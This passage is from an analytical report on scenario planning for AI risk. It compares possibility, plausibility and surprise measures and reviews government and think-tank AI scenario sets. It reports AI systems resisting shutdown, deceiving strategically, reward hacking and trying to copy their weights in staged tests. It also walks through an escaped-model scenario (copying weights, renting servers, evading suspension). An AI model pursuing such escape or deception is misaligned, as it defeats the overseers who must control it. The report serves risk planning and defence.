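- **Falsified.** Someone has shown that background knowledge rules the hypothesis out.
- **Merely articulated.** Someone has stated the hypothesis, but nobody has yet verified or falsified it.

Particle physics offers an example of the second. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without producing such a black hole. Betz (2016) cites their safety reviews in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*.

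Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, uses these distinctions to resolve a dilemma about which scenarios planners should accept. If they accept only what someone has positively shown to be possible ("modal inductivism"), they will miss any disaster that nobody has studied, but if they accept everything that nobody has ruled out ("modal falsificationism"), they will collect new dangers faster than scientists can refute them. Betz proposes reporting which kind of possibility each scenario is. He once struggled to decide which kinds should count in policy, but by 2015 he thought the question was badly posed because all of them should. On this view, a merely articulated AI scenario may justify paying for research before it justifies an expensive precaution.

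Joel Katzav, another philosopher of climate science, thinks Betz's standard is too demanding to use, and it is hard to see how anyone could check a scenario against everything known. In *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* he proposes that a possibility need only be consistent with at least approximate knowledge of the basic way things are, and not be known to be false. A planner would then check the escaped-model scenario against how networks, chips and cloud billing generally work. This is more practical, but in AI some of the basics are in dispute, such as whether a model has goals it would pursue outside its tests.

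Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* explains why he prefers possibilities to probabilities. Around 2010, leading climate models could simulate a collapse of the main Atlantic current system this century only if modellers added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. Nobody could reliably estimate how much this flaw distorted the forecasts, because the models were themselves the main tool for such calculations. Corey Dethier objects that every model simplifies and that simplified models can be reliable. Katzav replies that he objects only to probabilities whose error nobody can estimate, not to simplification itself. AI tests raise a similar difficulty if researchers can't tell how a model's behaviour in a test relates to its behaviour elsewhere.

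### Plausibility, probability and surprise

Planners have long argued about whether plausible scenarios should also have probabilities. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenerios*, sets out both positions. One side wants managers to treat all the scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each. The other accepts Bayesian probabilities that openly include assumptions, imagination and expert judgement. Treating scenarios as equally likely still assigns them probabilities, such as 25 per cent each in a set of four. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, want to loosen distinctions that the field has accepted for decades, some of which they consider unproductive, though they call their propositions tentative. Planners can use both standards by judging a whole scenario on its plausibility and giving probabilities only for some of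 its steps.

In the mid-twentieth century, the British economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed an alternative to probability, which was to rate how surprised a person would be if an outcome occurred, given their current view of the world. On a scale from 0 to 10, 0 means that little stands in the way of the outcome and 10 means that it seems impossible. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, argues that risk analysts should adopt the idea, partly because it directs attention to obstacles. For the escaped model, a planner would list the developer's network controls, the cost of servers and the cloud company's checks, and ask how surprising it would be for a model to overcome each.

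Unlike probabilities, degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total. If an official gives three escape routes surprise values of 3, 4 and 6, and a colleague then thinks of a fourth, the official can rate it 5 without changing the others. She can also give 0 both to a model escaping within five years and to no model escaping in that time, if she sees no real obstacle to either. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) illustrates the advantage with a fair coin and a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Both may get odds of 50:50, but the odds for the coin are based on evidence, while those for the match reflect ignorance. Possibility theory, a mathematical system related to Shackle's, can record the difference.

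The price becomes clear when one combines steps or routes. Writing *s* for potential surprise, Shackle's rules are:

s(A or B) = min(s(A), s(B))

s(A and B) = max(s(A), s(B given A))

Under the second rule, a story is as surprising as its most surprising step. A story of ten steps each rated 2 is therefore also rated 2, whereas the probability of the earlier ten-step story fell to 11 per cent. Under the first rule, an escape with ten separate routes each rated 6 is also rated 6, whereas the probabilities of ten unlikely routes add up to a substantial chance of an escape. Shackle's measure therefore does not account for how extra steps make a story less likely or how extra routes make a harm more likely. It can help planners decide what to consider, but it is a poor guide to how often something will happen.

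### The water attack and the escaped model, step by step

The water attack has five main steps. The group obtains a capable model, gets its help with hacking, breaks into the company's office network, reaches the equipment that controls pumps and valves, and keeps the water off long enough to matter.

There is evidence for the first three steps. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial model, the British government accepts in the guide to its risk register that AI can help less skilled people carry out cyberattacks, and criminals broke into the office systems of South Staffordshire Water in 2022. That company kept supplying water as normal, so the incident is not evidence for the fourth step. Better evidence for that step comes from Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where hackers took over a controller at the water authority's booster station in November 2023 and staff switched to manual operation.

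The large outage scenario is based on an analogy with Ukraine, where hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in December 2015. But the hackers were a skilled group that had prepared for months, and the power companies restored supply within hours, largely by sending people to operate equipment by hand. The scenario therefore assumes that an AI model can replace most of that skill and preparation, and that the water company can't recover the way the Ukrainian companies did. The water company's engineers could probably check the second assumption in a day.

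In the escaped-model scenario, the model tries to copy itself, gets its weights past the developer's security, obtains servers, runs itself on them and survives attempts to stop it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates a system's ability to undermine control from its propensity to do so. The first step, trying to copy itself, depends on propensity, and the evidence for that propensity comes from staged tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes one study in which a model tried to copy its weights out more often under conditions designed to provoke such attempts.

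Evidence for the next three steps is partial and conflicting. The AI agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 are a precedent for getting past a developer's restrictions, but transferring a large model to an outside system is a different task from reaching that system. Uuk and colleagues compare two studies of copying and restarting. Pan and colleagues found that AI systems could replicate themselves, while Black and colleagues tested separate parts of the task and found that the models fell short. Neither study showed a model replicating itself for long against realistic obstacles, such as the need to acquire resources and avoid detection.

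The usual analogy for the last step is a computer worm. Conficker, released in 2008, was still on many machines years later, despite an organised effort to remove it. However, a worm is small and can sit unnoticed on an ordinary computer, while an advanced model needs expensive chips that someone has to pay for and power. It is therefore an assumption that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and how plausible it is depends on who owns the computers that could run such a model.

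In Betz's terms, the water attack is close to a verified possibility, but it falls short because steps that are each possible may not be possible together. For instance, a company might be exposed to remote attack only because it has modern equipment that also makes recovery easy. The escaped model is a merely articulated possibility. The study by Black and colleagues may rule it out for the models they tested, but Betz defines possibility relative to a date, and later models may be more capable.

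### Grading the evidence for loss of control

Uuk and colleagues made an unusually systematic attempt to judge such evidence. Three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess, but the authors found no structured review of how good the evidence was. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to predict or steer a system reliably, which is broader than Bengio and colleagues' definition. But they examine only systems that seek power and resist correction, so they do not cover a gradual handover of decisions to AI.

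Researchers used published threat models to identify eight properties that a system might need to escape control, and chose 19 studies that test for them. Because some studies covered more than one property, there were 25 assessments. For each, three authors judged whether the test measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They rated each point as reasonable, "proceed with caution" or insufficient.

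Evidence counted as "speculative" if any of its scores was insufficient. If none was insufficient and at least two were reasonable, it counted as "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on the direction of the result. The rest counted as "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The authors then combined the assessments for each property, and repeated the exercise imagining stricter and more generous raters.

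| Property | Assessments | Grade | Stricter rater | More generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting independently | 3 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning a wrong goal that works in training | 1 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
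| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in its training rewards | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
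| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs to achieve something | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues describe the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports the concern but has serious limitations, not that the event is unlikely. Their term rates the evidence, so it differs from the plausibility test used to decide whether to include a scenario. The escaped-model scenario can pass that test even though the evidence for autonomous replication is only speculative.

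The grade is fairly coarse. Of the 25 assessments, 20 came out as weakly plausible or weakly implausible. Strategic deception, with seven assessments, has the same grade as goal misgeneralisation, which rests on a single study, and the authors think that study's results may show random or inconsistent behaviour instead.

The overall verdict of "weakly plausible" describes most of the individual properties and is not a result for the case as a whole. Uuk and colleagues describe the properties as necessary contributors to loss of control. If each one really were necessary, the case would be no stronger than its weakest part, and they grade situational awareness as weakly implausible. They avoid this conclusion by not combining the grades, which is defensible because no validated model specifies how the properties work together.

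They call the assessment a monitoring baseline, not an upper bound on the risk, mainly because it covers systems available up to mid-2025. Theory predicts that some dangerous behaviour will appear only in more capable systems, and weak results from less capable ones can't refute that. The properties may also reinforce one another in ways that separate tests miss. Responsible researchers may be unwilling to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous properties, so the evidence could stay weak even if the capability existed.

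These are good reasons not to treat the grades as an upper limit, but they would apply equally if the danger were small. The baseline is useful only if someone repeats the assessment. Situational awareness is an obvious place to start because it is the only property whose direction depends on the rater, and because Bengio and colleagues have since reported that models distinguish tests from real use more often.

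### Disguised probability and the taste of the room

A sceptic could say that plausibility is just unquantified probability. When planners call a story implausible, they often mean that it is too unlikely to consider. Uuk and colleagues cite Glette-Iversen and colleagues' definition of plausibility, which combines likelihood with judgements about the supporting knowledge. In some formal theories, an event's degree of possibility is an upper limit on its probability.

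Plausibility and probability can't be the same, because they can move in opposite directions. Adding a stolen password and a rented server to "a model escapes" makes the scenario more plausible by supplying a mechanism, but also less probable. Katzav rejects the upper-limit reading too, because it brings back the problems that made probabilities unreliable. Probability ranges have a similar weakness. Curry (2019) points out that they require credible upper and lower bounds on the outcomes, including the worst case, which often nobody can supply.

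The sceptic has a better case on selection, because a team that picks six scenarios from the many plausible ones will have considered how likely each one is. The team should admit this. Betz cites Sven Ove Hansson's observation that where people draw the line between possible and impossible can influence a decision as much as their decision rule does.

Judgements of plausibility may also depend on who makes them. Security engineers may find a technical escape convincing and a slow loss of political influence vague, while political scientists may think the reverse. Written criteria help, but perhaps less than one would hope. In Uuk and colleagues' study, all three raters agreed on 60 per cent of the 75 scores. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was only 0.24. Uuk and colleagues attribute this partly to the high share of individual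 ratings, 79 per cent, that were "proceed with caution", the middle option. A measure designed for such lopsided data gives 0.67, but much of the agreement still came from raters choosing that option. The raters were also applying fixed questions to published studies, and scenario workshops usually lack both.

The best remedy is probably to record the basis for each step, as with the water attack, and to ask people with different expertise to challenge it. They may still disagree about the whole scenario, but they will know whether they disagree about the model's skill or the water company's ability to run its pumps by hand.

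### Surprises that a plausibility test might exclude

The opposite complaint is that a test based on current knowledge will exclude scenarios that current knowledge wrongly treats as impossible. Derbyshire warns that events will come as a surprise if analysts draw the bounds of the possible too narrowly, but that policymakers will stop taking the analysis seriously if the bounds are too wide.

Betz's scheme reduces the problem, because a strange scenario can stay on the list as merely articulated until someone rules it out. It can't help when nobody has thought of a scenario, which may be the more common failure. Britain's influenza plan didn't account for people spreading the disease without symptoms. Nothing known at the time made such a disease impossible, so a plausibility test would have admitted the scenario if anyone had proposed it.

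The wording of the question may help people propose a wider range of futures. Derbyshire describes a randomised trial in which he and colleagues asked participants in a scenario exercise to set values for the factors behind each scenario. People asked for "extreme, yet still probable" values chose less extreme ones than people asked for surprising values. The trial didn't test Shackle's theory directly, and more extreme answers aren't necessarily better. But it suggests that organisers who mention probability will get a narrower set of futures.

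Shackle also recommended a "residual hypothesis", an extra category for everything the analysts haven't imagined. Analysts who use probabilities must decide how much of the 100 per cent to reserve for it, and people tend to reserve too little. Derbyshire gives the example of someone who believes an urn contains only red and black balls, and then draws a yellow one. If she had given yellow a probability of zero, Bayesian updating could never raise it, and she would have to start again with a new list. With potential surprise, she can add yellow without changing her other ratings. Statisticians do have methods for estimating the probability of an unseen category, such as an undiscovered species, but these need a long run of observations.

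A government can't learn from the residual which powers or equipment it will need. It can only keep some staff and money uncommitted, which will be hard to defend in a budget because officials can't say what the reserve is for.

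## How a set of scenarios is built

Planners who write down the first plausible futures they think of tend to produce variations on one story. To avoid this, most teams specify how the futures may differ before choosing which ones to write up. Each dimension of uncertainty, with its stated end points, is an axis. Working from axes mostly produces world scenarios. Safety engineers instead start from a diagram of who controls what and look for ways that control could fail, which produces threat scenarios like the escaped model.

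### From 27 uncertainties to five stories

Morphological analysis lists every combination of positions on the axes and removes the inconsistent ones. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1940s and used it to look for new kinds of jet engine. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used it to write scenarios for AI in 2030, working quickly to have them ready for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed, and GO-Science published the results in April 2025 as *AI 2030 Scenarios*.

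The team began with 27 uncertainties and clustered them into five: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each, it wrote an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At one end of the access axis, for example, big technology companies own most of the leading models and customers reach them through the companies' servers. At the other, start-ups and open-source projects play a much larger part, and more people run models on their own machines. GO-Science acknowledges that using only two ends is an "unrealistically binary simplification". It accepted this to keep the numbers manageable, and put the detail back when it wrote the stories.

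Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations. The team tested each end point against those on the other axes and eliminated combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent, which left thirteen. The experts then voted, which helped the team choose a final five that it considered diverse and interesting enough.

Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of ends, so a complete check takes 40 judgements. The method saves no work at this size, since the team could have read through all 32 futures instead. But it makes each question simpler and leaves the team with a reason for every future it removes. It does save work on larger problems. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) sets out 14 dimensions of AI risk with three or four positions each, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. Nobody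 could read through them all, but based on the numbers in the paper's calculation, a team would need to check only 981 pairs of positions.

Kilian and colleagues also asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of each position, and averaged the ratings for each pair. The consistency of a pair has to be judged separately, because two positions can each be very likely and still exclude each other.

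When each axis has two positions, ruling out one pair of positions on different axes removes a quarter of the combinations. In the 2023 case, that would be eight of the 32 futures, because the other three axes have 2³ combinations. A few exclusions can therefore do nearly all the narrowing. Four of them, each linking one axis to the next, could leave exactly 13 futures, though GO-Science may have reached its 13 differently. If the team wrongly rules out even one pair, it can lose many futures it should have kept.

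The vote also affects the result, because thirteen candidates can form 1,287 different sets of five. Variety depends on the whole set, so people who vote for the individual scenarios they find most interesting can easily miss it. GO-Science scored its finished scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high), which makes it possible to check how varied they were.

| Axis, 2023 edition | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
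|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Capability | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The scenarios cover most of the range on capability, but safety is poor in both futures with open access and good in all three with controlled access. The set has no future in which a few companies own AI and can't control it, so an official who tested policies against these scenarios might conclude that keeping AI in a few hands keeps it safe. An official worried about the escaped model would want to see that missing future. The closest scenario is Knife's Edge, which includes a system that may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully.

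Global cooperation never rises above 3 either, probably because the team chose not to include a largely favourable future. It made that choice because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need policy intervention, and the scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government.

### How pruning can delete the surprise

A small invented example shows how easily a sensible exclusion goes wrong. Suppose a team wants a varied set of AI incidents and chooses four two-way axes:

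- Someone intends the harm, or nobody does.
- The model is still under test, or its developer has released it.
- The harm falls first on the developer, or first on outsiders.
- The harm unfolds over days, or over years.

This gives 16 combinations and 24 pairwise judgements. An engineer on the team points out that a model under test runs in a closed environment, so it can hardly harm outsiders before it harms its own developer. The others agree and rule out pairing "under test" with "outsiders harmed first". This removes four of the 16 combinations: the intended and unintended versions, each over days and over years.

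That would have sounded like common sense at the start of 2026. But the pair occurred that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, as the evaluation group METR reported the following month. The team would have removed a surprising but possible combination in a step meant to remove only those that make no sense.

Tom Ritchey, who developed the modern computer-aided form of the method, distinguishes between pairs that contradict each other logically, pairs that conflict with experience, and pairs that people reject on ethical or political grounds. Only a logical contradiction justifies removing a pair permanently. A model under test could harm outsiders without any logical contradiction. The engineer's argument assumed that the test environment would contain the model, and a team that studies loss of control should be especially wary of any exclusion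 that depends on a control working.

If the team keeps every pair that isn't a contradiction, it may remove almost nothing and have to choose its handful of scenarios on some other basis. A reasonable compromise is to record the reason for each exclusion and restore the excluded combinations if that reason fails. In Betz's terms, the team would be treating those combinations as merely articulated possibilities, not falsified ones.

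A team can also miss a future without excluding anything. None of the four axes covers whether one AI agent acts alone or hundreds act together, so the 16 combinations don't distinguish between these cases.

### The June 2026 revision

In June 2026 the British government replaced the set with GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the office wrote with the government's AI Security Institute and technology department. In under three years, chatbots had given way to agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help, and investment and use had grown enormously. The Chinese company DeepSeek had ended America's uncontested lead, and US policy priorities had shifted from safety to growth.

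The end points of an axis can go out of date quickly. On the old capability axis, the lower end for 2030 was systems limited to "call and response" under human oversight. This was already out of date by 2026, and half of the original 32 combinations included it.

The team kept the main uncertainties but rearranged them after comments from reviewers. It made labour displacement a sixth axis, because the old axis for use combined how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. It moved constraints, such as shortages of chips and data, from the ownership axis to the capability axis, which they affect more directly. It also renamed safety "security" and rewrote all the evidence and stories.

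Each axis is now a five-point scale. In 2023 the team combined only the extremes and scored the finished stories. The new end points are relative to the present, so a 1 on capability still means systems substantially more capable than today's, and a 5 on security still allows for some malicious use. Scores from the two editions are therefore not comparable. Finer scales also take more work to check exhaustively. Six axes with two ends each give 64 combinations, but six with five positions each give 15,625, with 375 pairs of positions to judge.

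The five futures fall into three groups, according to whether progress in AI slows, continues or accelerates.

| Future, 2026 edition | AI progress to 2030 | What happens to misuse and control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Defences contain most harms, and people often give AI systems limited access and autonomy |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Open models nearly match closed ones, and malicious use is widespread because attack generally outpaces defence |
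| Augmented Growth | Continues | Allies share safety standards that keep most systems secure, and humans stay involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Systems are generally safe, but they displace many workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | AI systems with concealed goals have significant control over critical systems |

The new set is better in at least two ways. Take-Off combines concentrated ownership with poor security, which no 2023 scenario did. The team also added Augmented Growth, a more favourable future, to balance risks against opportunities.

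GO-Science gives its scenarios no likelihoods. It also assumes no policy intervention by the UK government, which lets officials add a policy to each scenario and see what difference it makes. This assumption makes the scenarios somewhat less realistic. The 2023 edition called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. In Augmented Growth, where allies agree on shared safety standards, it is also a little hard to see how Britain would take part without a policy of its own.

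A more serious problem for studying misuse and loss of control is that the security axis combines them. Its lower end describes both AI systems that evade human control and severe, widespread malicious use, and its upper end has neither. But an AI system that does exactly what its user asks is well controlled and also an excellent tool for the gang in the water attack. A world with well-controlled AI and widespread misuse and a world with poorly controlled AI and little misuse would both have to score somewhere in the middle. The team separated labour displacement from adoption because they can move independently, and the same argument supports separating misuse from loss of control.

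The stories partly make up for this, because Open Frontier is mainly about misuse and Take-Off about loss of control. However, this confines the most severe loss of control to the future with the fastest progress. GO-Science finds that AI systems operating outside human control could do significant harm even without dramatic gains in capability. A department that wants to test its plans properly should therefore also place the escaped model in Slow Burn. GO-Science encourages such additions. It asks policy teams to write more detailed versions for their own areas and notes that a point raised in one future may apply to all.

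The scenarios also generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use. GO-Science acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access could keep use low even if capability is high. One scenario in the 2023 set, Unpredictable Advanced AI, was such a case, scoring 5 on capability and only 2 on use.

### Starting from who controls what

A position on six axes describes the state of the world in 2030 but doesn't explain how an engineer would lose control of a model in a particular incident. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is better suited to that question. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a process within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

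In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents work on the company's own software. They based the company on what real developers have published. They define loss of control as people being unable to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. This is a lower bar than requiring that control be extremely costly or impossible to regain.

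They considered more familiar methods first. A fault tree traces an accident back to parts that failed, so it can miss an accident in which no part failed. Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps works reasonably well for cyberattacks, where specialists have decades of data and a standard way of breaking an attack into stages, but they have neither for loss of control.

STPA begins with the losses the company would find unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues list six, including loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They then identify eight hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. One hazard is that the safeguards don't match the model's real capabilities. Reversing a hazard gives a requirement, in this case that the safeguards always match or exceed those capabilities.

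The next step is to draw the diagram. It has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. The company's code is at the bottom. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The engineer and the agent each control something below them while someone above controls them.

The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe. The standard method has four categories: nobody gives the command when it is needed, someone gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. In one of the study's examples, the safety team orders an agent's shutdown after the agent has already done damage.

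Finally, the analyst asks what could cause each unsafe command, and the answers are the loss scenarios. The safety team might spot the problem at once but need approval from people who take too long to decide. Or the warning might sit in a queue in the monitoring system. No part has broken in either case, so a search for faulty parts would miss both.

The same questions work for the escaped model once it has reached rented servers. Take the command to suspend the account that pays for them:

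- The cloud company never gives it, because the payments are on time and nobody has complained.
- It suspends the wrong account, so an innocent customer loses service and the model keeps running.
- It suspends the right account a day after the model has copied itself to another provider.
- It suspends the account, then restores it when someone appeals with convincing documents.

These four scenarios require different preparations. Better detection helps with the first but not the fourth, which needs a stricter rule for reopening accounts.

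The list of possible causes soon becomes long. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate candidate loss scenarios for each unsafe command, and a separate model instance grouped them into general types. They warn that using language models this way can skew which scenarios analysts consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage. Grouping also carries a risk similar to that of pruning, because it can put an unusual scenario under a familiar heading and drop the details that made it unusual.

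The two related methods revealed problems that STPA might have missed. One examines how safeguards weaken in ordinary use. For example, the company may upgrade its model overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one, or agents may write more code while the number of reviewers stays the same. The other checks the developers' published safety rules for gaps. It showed that the rules name an authority that can widen a model's use inside the company, but none that can narrow it.

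Carlucci and colleagues say themselves that other analysts would plausibly draw a different diagram and get different hazards. Their diagram also covers only the company, so it can't show what happens to a model that is already running on someone else's servers. To show that, an analyst would have to add the cloud company, the police and any minister who can order a shutdown, and would quickly find out whether such a minister exists.

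The study also discarded a pattern in which information leaks as a side effect of an agent's normal work, because that pattern was unrealistic under the safeguards it assumed. That was fair because the study aimed to find the risks that remain with those safeguards in place. A government that uses the results to build a set of scenarios should probably restore the pattern, for the same reason that the invented team should have kept its four combinations.

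### Nine questions, four trajectories or a computer search

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used morphological analysis with more axes than the British government did. It started with 25 parameters and kept nine, dropping those it regarded mainly as causes or effects of others. One it dropped was security at AI companies, which it expected to matter mostly because a stolen model could spread or help a rival country catch up. That choice is defensible in a study of the whole world, but a study of the escaped model would lose its most important variable.

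Each of the nine parameters is a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations looked for conflicts among triplets as well as pairs, because three statements can be incompatible even if any two of them are compatible. For example, it held that one developer can't be a year ahead of all its competitors while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, unless an international agreement coordinates development. This is right if the leading developer is American, but the literal wording of both statements also fits a future in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, and the rule removes that future too.

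The think tank excluded some futures for reasons other than inconsistency. It left out those in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, and said it did so because misuse is more relevant to policy, not because its absence is unlikely. This saves readers' time, but it biases any test of whether to restrict powerful open models, since restriction will always look wise if every future with such models includes large-scale misuse. The think tank also dropped futures with neither automated AI research nor a reliable way of aligning AI with its developer's goals, because it considered misalignment less important in them. As in the British set, this leaves little room for scenarios in which AI progresses slowly and humans still lose control of it.

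The four exclusions that the think tank lists would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team must have narrowed these to about ten stories in the next stage, when it grouped similar futures and judged which differences would matter to a decision. It then revised the stories after expert review. The team had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict, but some reviewers expected a long standoff, so it wrote both endings. The finished set, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, has five core scenarios with two endings each. It sorts them by only two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Like the British government, the think tank decided not to give likelihoods.

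The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, chose a much simpler design. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It defines these futures using the OECD's indicators of AI capability, which are still in a trial version. Because the futures vary mainly along one axis, there are no combinations to prune, and officials can check fairly easily which path AI seems to be on. But capability alone is a poor guide to danger. In the British set, Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 on capability, yet defences contain most harms in the first and struggle in the second, largely because of who can obtain the models. A set that varied only in capability would not distinguish them.

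A third option is to have a computer search for varied scenarios. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) presents a program that produces sequences of events, whereas morphological analysis produces only end states. The analyst writes down who the actors are, what they want, which events can happen, and what each event requires and changes. The analyst also names the outcomes that distinguish one future from another and sets a maximum number of events. The program returns one story for every distinct outcome it can reach. It rejects stories in which an actor does something for no reason, nothing the organisation cares about changes, or the ending is what the organisation already expected.

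The program's test cases were wars and shipping routes, not AI. One case started from relations among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, each at war or not, which gives 32,768 conceivable outcomes. The program could reach eight of these with at most five events, and five different pairs were at war in at least one of the eight. Those five included all three pairs that actually fought before 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States.

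Anyone who followed the news in 2021 could easily have named those three pairs, so random choice is the wrong comparison, even though five pairs picked at random from the 15 would include all three only about 2 per cent of the time. Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the program after the wars, although it used starting data from before 2021, and they present the result as an illustration, not a standalone test. In the shipping case, the program found both the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

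The limit on events has a large effect on what the program finds. In the war case, the program reached five outcomes with a limit of four events, eight with five, nine with six and eleven with seven. With a limit of five, no story had China at war with anyone. An analyst could easily read this as a finding about China, when it is partly a result of the limit.

An analyst using the program to study the escaped model would have to specify the outcomes and events carefully. If the analyst distinguishes futures only by whether a model ends up running outside its developer's control, the program will return a single story for that outcome, even if there are ten routes to it. To get all ten, the analyst has to distinguish futures by route as well. The program can also use only the events on the analyst's list, so if none of them involves a model leaving its test environment, the model will stay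 there in every story.

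## What the methods guarantee

A team that lists every combination of positions on its axes can call the list complete, and a team that records its reasons can show why each future was included or excluded. Both guarantees depend on conditions the team supplied itself, and both are much weaker than the guarantee engineers get from a statistical technique also called the scenario approach.

### Complete, consistent and open to challenge

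These methods guarantee a complete set of scenarios only with respect to the axes the analysts choose. Mengesha and colleagues vary their loss-of-control scenarios along three two-way axes: whether access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse, whether the harm is tangible or intangible, and whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves recursively. These axes give eight combinations, and the set should include a scenario for each. It is not guaranteed to include one in which an employee helps the model escape, because they use intent as an axis for their other three classes of threat but not for loss of control.

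This kind of guarantee sets a definite number of scenarios, so anyone can check it by counting. Four classes with eight combinations each should give 32 scenarios, but the full rating matrix has 28 columns, so four combinations appear to be missing. There may be a good reason for leaving them out, for example if nobody could write a coherent story for them.

The scenarios may also cover only part of a combination. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, Mengesha and colleagues chose the more severe one. The milder cases therefore have no scenario, and a government that plans from the list has to assume that preparing for the severe case also prepares it for the milder ones.

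Morphological analysis guarantees that the surviving combinations are consistent with the team's recorded judgements, meaning that none contains a pair of positions the team ruled out. The team may have misjudged some pairs, and checking pairs can miss three positions that conflict only when all three are combined.

If the team also publishes its reason for each exclusion, readers can trace and challenge its assumptions. Votes are harder to challenge because they record people's preferences without the reasons for them.

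### One failure is enough

Planners often want to claim that a plan works in every admissible case. If *S* is the set of admissible scenarios and *p* is the plan, the claim is:

for every *s* in *S*, *p* works in *s*

A single scenario can refute the claim that a plan works in every admissible scenario. For example, a plan might rely on a British agency ordering the cloud company to suspend an escaped model's account. But the model could rent its servers from a provider in a country where British orders have no force. If that scenario is admissible and the order would fail, the claim is false, however many other scenarios the plan handles well. Refutation is especially useful under deep uncertainty because it doesn't require estimating how likely the scenario is.

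No number of successful tests can prove that a plan will always work. Even testing it against all eight combinations is not enough, because each combination covers many different cases. For example, "diffuse access, tangible harm, no self-improvement" covers an escape on a Tuesday afternoon or on Christmas Eve, with one copy of the model running or forty. A plan can therefore succeed in the story the team wrote for a combination and fail in another story that fits the combination equally well.

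A scenario can refute a plan only under certain conditions. People need to agree in advance what counts as working, or the plan's defenders can decide afterwards that suspending the account after three days was good enough. They must also accept the scenario as plausible, and a determined defender can call any awkward scenario far-fetched. Finally, someone has to judge that the plan would fail, usually without trying it. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that when a state has never acted, ratings of whether it could deploy a measure in time and whether the measure would work are informed guesses.

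A plan that fails in one scenario may still be the best available. The failure shows only that the plan does not always work, which its planners may never have claimed.

### The scenario approach in optimisation

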